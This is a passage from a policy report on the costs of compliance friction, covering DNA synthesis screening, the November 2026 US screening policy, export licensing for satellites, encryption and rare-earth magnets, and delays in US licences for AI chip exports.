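For several years the same controls applied to every agent on the list, however dangerous. In 2009 a government advisory board recommended that officials shorten the list or divide it by risk, and a 2010 executive order led them to select 13 agents for stricter controls. Laboratories that keep these agents now need three physical barriers, intrusion alarms and continuing checks on staff. But everyone who works with a given organism still bears the same burden.

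### Screening DNA orders

DNA screening is more selective because it sorts individual orders. In 2002, scientists showed that they could make poliovirus chemically, without a sample of the virus, so controlling stocks of live pathogens was no longer enough. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), private groups developed the first screening software in the mid-2000s, and the government issued voluntary guidance in 2010.

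Screening, unlike an ordeal mechanism, puts almost no burden on most customers. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* reports that SecureDNA, an automated system, returns a verdict of accepted, alert or denied faster than most web pages load. By comparison, normal delivery takes 24 hours for short pieces in many places and about a week for gene-length DNA, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025) from EBRC, an American consortium of engineering biologists.

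Nearly all the friction comes from human review. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* reports that software flags about 5% of orders and that reviewing a flagged order can take several hours. The suppliers interviewed for *Screening State of Play* disagreed about whether screening was expensive, but several said the largest cost was staff time for these reviews.

The average delay depends mostly on how often the software flags harmless orders. If it catches every dangerous sequence, then

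average added wait = (s + (1 − s) × m) × w

where s is the share of orders that contain a sequence of concern, m is the false-positive rate (the share of harmless orders flagged by mistake) and w is the extra wait for a flagged order. Suppose a supplier receives 10,000 orders, of which 50 contain a sequence of concern. Each review takes four hours of staff time and holds up the order for two days. Apart from the four hours, which fits the published estimate, these numbers are only illustrative.

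| False-positive rate | Orders flagged | Staff hours | Average added wait per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100 | 400 | 29 minutes |
| 4.5% | 498 | 1,992 | 2.4 hours |
| 20% | 2,040 | 8,160 | 9.8 hours |

The middle row roughly matches the reported 5% flag rate. At that rate, screening adds 2.4 hours to an average delivery time of about a week, and 95% of customers notice nothing. Nine in ten flagged orders are harmless, so better software could remove most of the remaining burden without letting anything dangerous through. One way is to remove genes that perform ordinary functions and also occur in harmless organisms from the database of dangerous sequences. Making the software less sensitive would also reduce false positives, but it could miss real threats.

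Customers whose orders are flagged still wait two days in every row of the table. Some will be flagged repeatedly, because the software detects dangerous sequences but not the customer's intentions. A laboratory developing an Ebola vaccine, for example, needs Ebola sequences. Even when a match is real, the customer is almost always a legitimate researcher, and often one working on defences. DNA screening doesn't slow biology as a whole, but its delays fall heavily on the same kind of scientist as the select agent rules do.

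### The cost of checking a customer

*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) gives British estimates of screening costs. Checking the sequence costs about £0.10 per order, and checking the customer costs £0.95 averaged over all orders for gene-length DNA. For an order that the software has flagged, the sequence check costs £0.53 and the customer check costs £73. If the whole £0.95 came from £73 checks, only about 1.3% of orders would get one. That is well below the 5% flag rate, perhaps because experts dismiss many matches before anyone looks into the customer.

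A cost of a few pounds or less per order is small for a buyer but can matter to a supplier with thin margins. DNA has become cheaper to make but screening has not become cheaper, as *Safety by design* points out, and this puts companies that screen voluntarily at a disadvantage. Small suppliers find the cost hardest to absorb. Seven of the organisations in *Screening State of Play* passed on to customers at least some of their costs for screening or for import and export procedures.

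Acelas and colleagues tested whether AI could do the tedious part of a customer check, which includes confirming where someone works, searching sanctions lists and looking for relevant publications. They gave five language models and two human experts the profiles of 41 researchers, each with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. The humans took 15.6 minutes per customer, which cost $14.04. When the best model gathered the information and a person reviewed its report, the check took 2.5 minutes and cost $1.18. The model's decisions about what to flag were right 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the humans, but the difference is too small to be meaningful in a sample this size.

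These figures exclude the slowest step, writing to a customer for more documents and waiting for the answer. The two human experts were co-authors of the study and were not professional screeners, and one works for a company that sells compliance software. All the models were released before November 2025, so newer ones may do better. The ordinary profiles involved no deception. In a separate trial with one fabricated customer, all ten AI set-ups caught most of the warning signs, but eight accepted a false claim. Acelas and colleagues recommend that people keep the final decision.

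Faster checks may also disadvantage some researchers. Students, technicians and start-ups that have not announced their work are harder to verify than a professor with a long list of publications. Acelas and colleagues expect researchers in poorer countries to face longer reviews for this reason. Suppliers could reduce the problem by asking for documents when a customer places an order instead of after the order is flagged, or by approving a customer for particular sequences and rechecking periodically.

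Acelas and colleagues suggest using the same kind of customer check to control access to AI models with biological capabilities. It suits hosted models well, because software can examine each request and pass a few to a reviewer. It suits chip exports less well, because officials can tell little from a chip about its intended use and have to investigate every buyer, which is the expensive part of DNA screening.

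### The US policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. It applies to anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, and they will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must do the following, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats:

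- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units, or bases, that make up DNA) through software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

The rules extend to benchtop synthesizers, which let laboratories print their own DNA. New machines must run only jobs that verified software has authorised, with limited exceptions for working offline. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, written for research institutions, explains that the health and agriculture departments will maintain a public list of approved suppliers. A scientist therefore only has to check the list, while the supplier does the screening. But the penalties fall on the buyer's side. Violators can lose their funding at once and be barred from federal grants for up to five years,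 and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days and reach full force in October 2027. They replace a 2024 framework that relied largely on suppliers vouching for themselves. Under its original timetable, suppliers would have started screening sequences of at least 200 nucleotides in April 2025 and lowered that minimum to 50 in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took 15 months longer. The government's own procedures have thus delayed a safeguard, the 50-nucleotide minimum, by about a year.

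Citing a report in *Science*, 王 (2026) writes in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that several biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but pointed out gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks it will make misuse harder, but he criticises it for leaving pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides unchecked and for covering only federally funded researchers. By one estimate, about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says the rules for benchtop machines do not cover those already in laboratories, which the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back. She adds that scientists can modify DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch.

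Monrad and colleagues call the policy a big step but say that, as far as they know, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines. They also want better ways to pass signs of misuse to the police, because if a supplier only refuses an order, the customer can try another supplier. The new duty to report flagged orders should help.

NIST has to write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, verify the software, and test both software and suppliers with simulated attacks. NTI notes that the policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and may not get the money. If it falls behind, there may be too few approved suppliers when the buying requirement takes effect, and lawful researchers would face unintended delays like those caused by understaffed licensing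 offices. Esvelt also expects biosafety officers at research institutions to have much more work.

The simulated attacks matter because a supplier can screen every order and still miss a dangerous one. According to Hopkins, a company sold a fragment of smallpox DNA in 2006 without adequately vetting the buyer. Monrad and colleagues treat reliable detection as a goal for 2030, which suggests that they do not think the industry has achieved it yet. Regular testing would show whether the friction catches anyone, which the select agent reports could not.

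### Private buyers and suppliers abroad

The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill in Congress, would close the largest gap by covering every company that sells synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, to anyone in the United States. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules. Suppliers would have to check customers and sequences, and would share information through a system designed to spot a suspicious purchase split among several companies. Auditors would test suppliers at random intervals, and violators could owe up to $750,000.

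The bill also tries to limit the burden on lawful customers. Suppliers could offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record, and could skip the customer check for clearly harmless sequences. Those provisions would reduce delay where the risk is lowest. However, faster review would do little for a new company and could help an insider at a trusted university.

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the bill in January 2026. A House bill on the same subject followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless they become law first. NTI wants sponsors to combine the bills and pass the result early in the new Congress. Major American DNA companies back legislation for the whole market, and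 scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter covered in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Companies that already screen would benefit from a law that made their competitors do the same, and Hopkins warns that the rules could favour large suppliers.

Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening mandatory for companies selling in the European Union, with penalties of up to 5% of global annual revenue. Hopkins expects the EU to adopt it in 2027. Until then, screening in Europe remains largely voluntary and uneven, and RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* describes concern that buyers or suppliers will exploit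 the differences. A similar New Zealand bill has stalled over unrelated provisions on genetic modification.

A buyer who wants to avoid screening can therefore look abroad. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening procedures that outsiders can identify. That count overstates the gap, because some suppliers may screen without advertising it and a small company counts as much as a large one. China has no national screening rule, for example, but its large suppliers BGI and Tsingke belong to an industry consortium whose members commit to screening.

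American buyers also have enough purchasing power to influence foreign suppliers. They account for 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, and Hopkins estimates that American requirements could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders, since foreign companies would have to comply to keep selling to the United States. The November policy will have less influence because it applies only to federally funded purchases. A supplier could screen only those orders, though it may find it simpler to treat all customers alike.

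Federally funded researchers cannot avoid the policy by ordering from another country, because it covers their purchases wherever the supplier is. The drug rules at least kept unapproved products out of American pharmacies, but the DNA policy lets suppliers that do not screen sell to anyone without a federal grant, including privately funded companies and terrorists. Until Congress extends the requirement to all sales, publicly funded scientists will be the most certain to face a check, and an attacker will face one only if the chosen supplier screens all its customers.

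## Export licensing outside AI: where sales and production move

A buyer waiting for an export licence may be able to try another supplier, as a customer can when one DNA supplier is too strict. How much business a slow licence drives away depends on what else the buyer can get and how soon. Commercial satellites, encryption software and rare-earth magnets show three different outcomes.

### What a day of delay costs

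*Trading on Time*, by Djankov, Freund and Pham, studies delays in ordinary trade. It uses a World Bank survey that asked 345 freight forwarders, the companies that arrange shipments, how long a standard container takes to get from a factory in a country's largest city onto a ship. The answers ranged from 5 days in Copenhagen to 116 in Bangui, in the Central African Republic. Administrative steps such as customs, tax procedures and inspections caused about three-quarters of the delay, and poor roads and ports caused the rest, so the data mostly measure compliance friction.

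Slow countries also tend to be poor and remote, which would reduce their exports anyway. Djankov and colleagues therefore compared countries in the same regional trade agreement selling to the same customer, such as Argentina and Uruguay selling to Brazil. In simplified form, their equation is

ln(exports of A ÷ exports of B) = a − b × ln(days in A ÷ days in B) + other factors

In most of their estimates, a 1% increase in the time it takes to export reduces a country's exports by 0.3% to 0.5%. The median country takes 27 days, so one more day adds 3.7% to its export time. Using an estimate of 0.35%, that extra day reduces its exports by about 1.3%, roughly as much as moving the country 70 km further from its customers.

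Trade can also affect delay, because busy ports get congested or invest in faster equipment. To check for this, Djankov and colleagues looked at landlocked countries, whose exports have little influence on how long containers spend in the neighbouring country. The effect of delay on trade was even larger there, though the sample was small and mostly African. Delay also reduced exports more for goods that lose value quickly, such as fresh tomatoes.

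Hummels and Schaur's *Time as a Trade Barrier* (2013) estimates the cost of delay from how exporters to the United States chose between fast, expensive air freight and slow, cheap sea freight. It finds that each day in transit was equivalent to a tariff of 0.6–2.1%. *Revisiting Time as a Trade Barrier* (2018) estimates that a day of border procedures is equivalent to a tariff of 0.82 percentage points, and attributes the effect to the time spent preparing documents.

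These figures come from delays of days or weeks, while an export licence can take months. If each day of a 180-day wait cut exports by a further 1.3%, the wait would cut them by about 90%. If the equation above still held, adding 180 days to the median country's 27 would cut exports by about half. Neither estimate is reliable, because the slowest country in the data took only 116 days.

An unpredictable wait can cost more than a known one of the same average length. Suppose a factory needs a part on a fixed date. If the licence always takes 90 days, the factory orders the part 90 days ahead. If the licence is equally likely to take 30 days or 150, the average is still 90, but the factory has to order 150 days ahead to be safe. Half the time, the part then arrives 120 days early and has to be stored. If the factory orders only 90 days ahead, half the time its production line stands idle for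 60 days. The factory can avoid both costs by buying from a supplier that needs no licence.

Importers in Peru face this choice on a smaller scale. Carballo, Graziano and colleagues found in *Border Processing, Trade Costs and New Trade Policy* (2017) that half of shipments cleared the port of Callao within 12 days, but some took more than 40. They estimated that about a quarter of the cost of processing came from the risk of missing a delivery date, and the rest from the extra time firms allowed to avoid missing it. The cost was equivalent to a tariff of almost 50% for new importers and 14% for established ones. In the published version, *Import Processing and Trade Costs* (2025), the overall cost was equivalent to a tariff of up to 18%.

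Djankov and colleagues could not separate the effect of uncertainty from that of delay, because the slowest countries were also the least predictable. *Time, uncertainty and trade flows* (Ansón, Arvis and colleagues, 2020) separated the two using records of international parcel deliveries. An extra day in transit reduced trade by just under 1%, and an extra day of uncertainty by just over 1%.

### Satellites under the munitions rules

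The United States has controlled commercial satellites as weapons for most years since 1976. In 1996 it moved communications satellites to the Commerce Department's more lenient dual-use list. After a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed, engineers from the manufacturers Loral and Hughes, without a government licence, reviewed the accident with Chinese engineers. The Defense Department concluded that they had very likely led China to the true cause, and officials feared that this would help China's missile programme. Congress returned the satellites to the munitions list in March 1999.

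Commercial satellites were then subject to the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which applied to sales to allies as well as to China. An American company needed a technical assistance agreement from the State Department before it could discuss technical details with a foreign customer or take part in bidding. The average wait for an agreement rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), based on a survey of 202 space companies and business units.

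The State Department denied only about 1% of these companies' licence applications, but the companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales to the licensing process over those four years, mainly because it took so long. That was about 1% of the industry's revenue but 17% of its foreign sales. The companies made these estimates themselves and most wanted looser rules, so the total may be too high. But since so few applications were denied, most of the lost sales probably came from friction.

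Compliance costs were heaviest for small suppliers. In 2006 they came to 7.7% of foreign sales for makers of simpler parts and materials, compared with 1.1% for the main contractors. Across the industry, 16% of companies had decided not to apply for licences in future.

In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began marketing satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained no parts subject to the American munitions rules. Customers could launch them on Chinese rockets without American permission. Alcatel's market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to more than 20% in 2004, according to The Space Review. Com Dev, a maker of satellite equipment, said in Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) that it had reduced its reliance on American parts because the licence delays were "unacceptable". Some American companies said that the European Space Agency had told European firms to find suppliers outside the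 United States and had paid to develop competing products.

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), 336 of the 3,780 organisations that responded had avoided exporting products under the munitions rules, and 128 said that export controls had helped create foreign competitors. One company wrote that customers in allied countries treated it as "the supplier of last choice." But only 19 organisations had moved production or research out of the United States. Production shifted mainly because foreign companies expanded.

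Congress allowed a reversal in 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to the dual-use list in November 2014. Via Satellite (2011) reported that the State Department had expected a Commerce licence to take less than half as long as its own. The ban on sending satellites or American components to China remained.

### How much of the decline the licences caused

American companies lost world market share after 1999, but the size of the loss depends on the measure. The Air Force Research Laboratory gives three measures.

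| Measure | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–98) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 79% | 65% |
| The same, geostationary only | 72% (1994–98) | 66% | 62% |

The fairest comparison counts only geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator. In the late 1990s American manufacturers also launched large groups of satellites into lower orbits for networks such as Iridium and Globalstar, which raised the American share to a level unlikely to last under any export rules.

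Estimates of lost sales vary even more. The Space Review puts them at $2.5 billion to $6 billion since 1999, while the industry's trade association claimed $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, according to Space Daily's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*. In 2000 the trade magazine Via Satellite wrote that the controls had certainly done harm, but that it might be impossible to say how much of the decline they had caused.

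Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, argues that the usual account exaggerates the effect of the strict US export rules on satellite makers. The American share of satellite manufacturing revenue was already recovering by 2009 and reached a record 69% in 2013, while the rules still applied. Its sharpest fall coincided with the dot-com collapse, when Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt. Europe and China also had military and economic reasons to build their own satellite industries, whatever the United States did.

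Alcatel's space business became part of Thales Alenia Space, whose best-selling ITAR-free satellite turned out to contain controlled American parts. The US government later fined several suppliers for shipping these parts without licences. Thales had dropped its ITAR-free line by 2013, before the rules changed.

Hoffner's point about timing is a particularly strong objection to the market-share argument. Satellites usually launch at least three years after they are ordered, and the statistics count them in the year of launch. Customers had therefore ordered most of the satellites launched in 1999–2001 before the rules changed. Slow licences can explain little of the fall in the geostationary share from 72% to 66%, leaving only the later drop from 66% to 62% as possible evidence of their effect. The same lag strengthens the evidence of recovery, because customers ordered the satellites launched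 in 2013 while the strict rules still applied.

The licences probably had only a modest effect on total American sales of complete satellites. They did more harm to small suppliers, and they pushed customers who wanted a Chinese launch towards Europe. Total revenue recovered, but the small suppliers may not have, since a European company that has redesigned its satellites to avoid an American part has little reason to put it back.

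The rules were meant to slow China, but none of these studies measured whether they did. Hoffner recommends research on this question and notes that in 2000 China launched the first test satellite for its alternative to GPS.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption software was also on the munitions list, so American companies needed a licence to export strong products. Many sold a weaker version abroad instead. Netscape, a leading early browser maker, offered a domestic edition with 128-bit keys and an international one with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a modern computer can try them all within days. A 128-bit key has about 300 trillion trillion times as many.

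The government let favoured foreign customers buy stronger encryption first. It eased controls for financial institutions and for products with key recovery, which lets someone other than the user regain access to the encrypted data. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000), a December 1998 rule let companies export 56-bit products to users worldwide without individual licences. Banks, health organisations and online merchants in selected countries could get 128-bit products. Chalmers described the 56-bit encryption permitted for other foreign buyers as "weak as water".

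In January 2000 the government allowed companies to sell encryption of any strength to most foreign customers after a one-time technical review. It still prohibited sales to seven countries that it considered supporters of terrorism. The industry saw the change as a victory, according to Diffie and Landau's *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000).

By then, buyers could get strong encryption elsewhere. Computerwoche cites BestCrypt, a Finnish product, and describes how American companies used foreign businesses to avoid the restrictions. In 1997 RSA, a leading American encryption company, acquired a Japanese firm to form a subsidiary outside the American rules. Sun Microsystems announced that it would sell a 128-bit product developed in Moscow. Software development is easier to move than satellite production because a company can write software wherever the rules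 are lightest, without building a new factory.

The restrictions probably did delay the wide use of strong encryption, but mainly among people who were not looking for it. Until the rules changed, foreign users who accepted the standard American browser got weak encryption. So did most Americans, because the strong domestic version, though legal for them, was harder to get than the international one. Foreign governments and careful criminals, the users a security measure should hinder most, could buy a product like BestCrypt.

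This evidence comes from the history of rules and products and does not measure how many people used strong encryption. Adoption might have been slow even without the restrictions, because few people shopped or banked online in the mid-1990s. The restrictions on ordinary foreign customers lasted several years, but we can't assume they delayed strong encryption by that long.

### China's rare-earth licences

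In both American cases, the government lost some control as buyers turned to suppliers abroad. China's rare-earth licences have so far had a different result, because buyers have few other suppliers. Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which manufacturers need for strong magnets in car motors, electronics and weapons. China has about 90% of the world's rare-earth refining capacity, according to Zhou (2026).

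On 4 April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven rare earth metals and magnets that contain them. CSIS's *The Consequences of China's New Rare Earths Export Restrictions* describes this as a response to President Trump's tariff increases. Caixin Global (2025) reported that exporters need a separate licence for each shipment because the metal content varies. This "one batch, one license" rule lets officials delay each new order of magnets. They can raise or lower the pressure by changing how quickly they approve shipments, without changing the law.

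The licensing requirement cut China's exports of rare-earth magnets immediately. They fell to 2,627 tonnes in April 2025, 51% less than in March, according to SMM's *Rare earth permanent magnets exports in April 2025 hit a record low* (2025). In May they fell to 1,238 tonnes, 74% less than a year earlier. Most of this drop would not have shown in statistics for rare earths as a whole, because most of the 17 metals needed no licence. Total rare-earth exports fell by only 15.6% in April, according to Reuters' *China's export controls see April rare earth shipments tumble on month* (2025).

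Factories ran short of rare earths within about two months. In early June, a European industry group said the restrictions had shut several production lines and plants, and Suzuki stopped making some models because of a component shortage, according to Fortune (2025). The head of Germany's car industry association blamed the "slow pace" of the licensing process. Later that month, the research firm Wood Mackenzie reported that China had approved only about a quarter of the applications from car suppliers, according to Batteries International's *EV production facing dead end as China tightens rare earths grip* (2025).

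Some of the delay seems to have been accidental. GDN Online reported that Chinese customs officers also held up weaker magnets for household appliances because they were unsure how to apply the rules. Exporters could not easily tell whether a delay came from confusion or deliberate pressure, and the commerce ministry said only that it had approved "a certain number" of applications.

Shipments recovered once approvals sped up. Metalnomist's *China’s rare earth magnet exports slip in 2025 as controls tighten* (2026) puts 2025 exports at 57,390 tonnes, only 1.3% less than in 2024. Comparing this total with GDN Online's figures for the first five months shows that the lost trade came back later in the year.

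| Period in 2025 | Magnet exports (tonnes) | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| January–May | 19,132 | −14.5% |
| June–December | 38,258 | about +7% |
| Whole year | 57,390 | −1.3% |

By the end of the year, exporters had made up about three-quarters of their shortfall as of May, so the licences barely reduced the year's sales. The licences still shut factories, because a carmaker that runs out of magnets in June can't recover that month's production with magnets that arrive in October. The timing of licences therefore gave China powerful leverage for little lost revenue.

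New supply has been slow to appear. A year after the licences began, Zhou still described alternatives to Chinese rare earths as limited and often worse in cost and quality. The recovery in exports may make it harder for alternatives to develop, because a magnet factory elsewhere has to compete with Chinese magnets whenever officials approve exports quickly. The average export price of Chinese magnets also fell by 2.5% in 2025. Carmakers have good reason to want a second source, but investors can't count on a lasting shortage, so they have less reason to build than they would under a permanent ban.

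### Foreign availability and the time to substitute

Congress first recommended in 1969 that export controls take into account the availability of comparable foreign products, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). A later U.S. Senate bill would have allowed exports of strong encryption products whenever equally strong foreign products were generally available. Officials can use such a test to determine whether a substitute exists now, but not how long one would take to develop.

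That time matters as much as the length of the licence wait. If a licence takes T months and a buyer needs S months to find and switch to an acceptable substitute, then

delay to the buyer = the smaller of T and S

When a buyer can switch to a substitute almost immediately, a longer licence wait hurts the exporter but hardly delays the buyer. Determined encryption users were in this position in the late 1990s. When switching would take longer than getting the licence, the buyer has to wait for the licence, as carmakers did in 2025. Switching time differs between buyers of the same product, so someone who did not know that foreign encryption existed could wait years for the American version to improve.

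S can also shrink in response to the control. Alcatel was marketing ITAR-free satellites three years after the American rules tightened, and the first one flew on a Chinese rocket in April 2005, six years after the change. Customers who wanted a Chinese launch faced a long wait at first and a much shorter one later. A control can therefore cause delay in its early years and mostly divert sales after that. China's magnet licences may follow the same course more slowly, because building mines, refineries and factories takes longer than adapting a satellite design.

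The formula leaves out quality and price. A buyer who immediately finds a worse substitute is still partly affected by the control, and a government may be satisfied with that result. American companies often stress how easily customers can replace them, but "comparable" can cover a wide range of products.

Zheng's *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* reports a survey by the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies doing business in China. In the survey, 82% of companies said their delayed licences covered products with comparable foreign alternatives. Because of delays, 73% said they had lost sales to Chinese competitors and 55% to other foreign competitors. All three percentages are rounded multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests that only about eleven companies answered those questions. The companies also had an interest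 in faster licences, and they reported their own losses, not how well their customers managed with the substitutes.

The same survey suggests another drawback of slow licensing. About 27% of companies (probably three) reported that the Chinese government had retaliated in their sector, including in rare-earth approvals. If both governments use licences this way, the outcome depends on whose customers can find substitutes sooner. American officials can speed up their own licensing decisions, but the United States can't quickly build an industry to make rare-earth magnets.

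## AI chip licences: how long the delays are and what they did

Chinese companies that want advanced AI chips have better alternatives than carmakers had for rare-earth magnets, but worse ones than foreign buyers had for American encryption. China makes its own AI chips, but they have yet to match some of the H200's capabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). American licensing could therefore hold back Chinese AI developers. It is hard to tell how much effect the delays alone have had, because US officials have also refused some sales and limited the size of others, and Beijing has blocked imports that Washington had approved.

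### Refusals, country tiers and conditions

On 7 October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China, and it reviewed applications under a presumption of denial. Chips below the performance limit needed no licence, so Nvidia designed weaker chips to stay under it. The rule created little friction at first, because hardly anyone faced a long wait that ended in approval. In October 2023 BIS tightened the limit and extended licensing to dozens of other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. BIS generally expected to approve sales to those countries, so exporters mainly faced delay.

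In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have covered the whole world. It divided countries into three groups:

- The United States and 18 close allies and partners could buy advanced chips without a licence.
- Most other countries needed licences, and each had a national limit equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027.
- China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes still faced a presumption of denial.

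Buyers in the middle group had two ways to avoid most of the friction. An order of up to about 1,700 H100s needed no licence and did not count towards the national limit. A company that met security and reporting requirements could also become a verified end user and import large quantities under a single authorisation. A company based in an allied country could use this status to build data centres in most of the world, as long as it kept at least 75% of its AI computing power in the allied group and no more than 7% in any one country outside it.

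Under this rule, a Brazilian university could have bought 200 chips with little trouble, while a company planning a 60,000-chip data centre in Brazil would have had to have its security inspected. This resembles an ordeal mechanism with a proper check, since buyers who accepted inspection would have got their chips sooner. However, the national limits were a ration, so an unverified buyer could not get past them by waiting.

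On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, so there are no records of how long its licences took or how many buyers sought verified status. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the rule was not worth replacing and would have stymied the global AI ecosystem (Shepardson and Freifeld, Reuters). The administration has instead negotiated separate terms with countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and it loosened controls on the Emirates that month. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that rescinding the rule without a replacement had left loopholes that might let chips reach Beijing.

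The January 2026 rule for the H200 and similar chips instead moved from refusal towards friction. An exporter must meet every condition below to qualify for case-by-case review. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes the conditions in detail.

| Condition | What the exporter has to show | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The chip scores below 21,000 for total processing performance and has memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | Keeps newer chips under a presumption of denial |
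| US availability | The chip is already on sale in the United States, with the number sold | Rules out chips made only for export |
| US supply | The order will not delay American buyers or take factory capacity from similar or better chips for them | Can block sales when chips are scarce |
| 50% limit | Total shipments to China and Macau stay within half of those to US customers | Caps the quantity |
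| End use | No military, intelligence or weapons use, and no banned user, even remotely | Requires investigation of the buyer |
| Customer screening | The buyer vets its own customers and secures the data centre, and the exporter lists remote users in certain countries | Adds work for each buyer |
| Testing | An independent US laboratory confirms the specifications before each shipment | Adds a step to each shipment |

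Total processing performance is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 scores about 15,800 and has a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, well below both limits. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed the limits, so they are ineligible regardless of testing or customer screening.

The conditions also apply only to direct exports from the United States to buyers in China or Macau. If a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore applies for the same chip, it still faces a presumption of denial. The new policy therefore replaced a near-ban with friction only for direct exports of one class of chip, and it still limited their quantity.

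### How long exporters wait

BIS took an average of 38 days to process a licence application in fiscal 2023. Its annual report for fiscal 2025 gives averages of 60 days for calendar 2024 and 62 for 2025. BIS calls these times expeditious because they are below the 90-day legal limit. In January 2026, the export lawyers Timura and Toussaint wrote in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* that processing times had reached their highest level in more than 30 years. Exporters of advanced technology report much longer waits than the official average.

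| Measure | Period | Days |
|---|---|---|
| BIS average, all licences | Fiscal 2023 | 38 |
| BIS average, all licences | 2024 | 60 |
| BIS average, all licences | 2025 | 62 |
| Industry average, certain chip exports to allies | First half of 2025 | 76 |
| CSIS survey, median for firms without China as a main market (7 firms) | Early 2026 | 135 |
| CSIS survey, median for firms with China as a main market (20 firms) | Early 2026 | 210 |

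The official average covers everything BIS licenses, including firearms and fracking equipment. It also counts only the applications that BIS has finished processing, so an agency that leaves its hardest cases undecided can look faster than it is. If an office decided 90 of 100 applications in 40 days and held the other ten for a year, it would report an average of 40 days until it decided those ten, which would raise the average to about 73.

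In a CSIS survey, 56% of firms reported an average wait of more than 180 days and a third reported more than 300, while only 22% reported an average within the legal limit. About two-thirds of the respondents were in the semiconductor industry, so these figures are a better guide to chip exports than the official average. They do not estimate the wait for a typical licence, however, because each firm counts once no matter how many applications it files.

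The gap between 210 and 135 days is weaker evidence than it looks that licences for China take longer. The figures compare two types of firm, and CSIS did not ask about waits by destination, so the answers from companies whose main market is China may include waits for licences to Japan. The other group had only seven firms, so its median of 135 days is one firm's answer.

The US-China Business Council's survey of July 2026 also drew 31 responses. According to Zheng, 66% of companies reported licences pending for at least three months, and 31% reported licences pending for one to two years. Before the current administration, 56% said, similar licences had taken one to three months. The survey includes some unfinished applications, which the official average leaves out, but it counts a company in the 66% even if only one of its applications was delayed. Both surveys probably over-represent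 dissatisfied exporters, who want faster licensing.

Despite these problems, the surveys and official figures can all be roughly right. A typical licence probably takes about two months, while many semiconductor exporters wait half a year or more. Neither survey measures how long a licence for an H200-class chip takes.

### Too few staff or decisions from the top

BIS has lost 101 employees since 2024, or 19% of its workforce, according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation from April 2026 reprinted by TTNews. The unit that handles licences lost nearly a fifth of its staff, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licences. Congress gave BIS 23% more money for fiscal 2026, but most of the increase was for enforcement.

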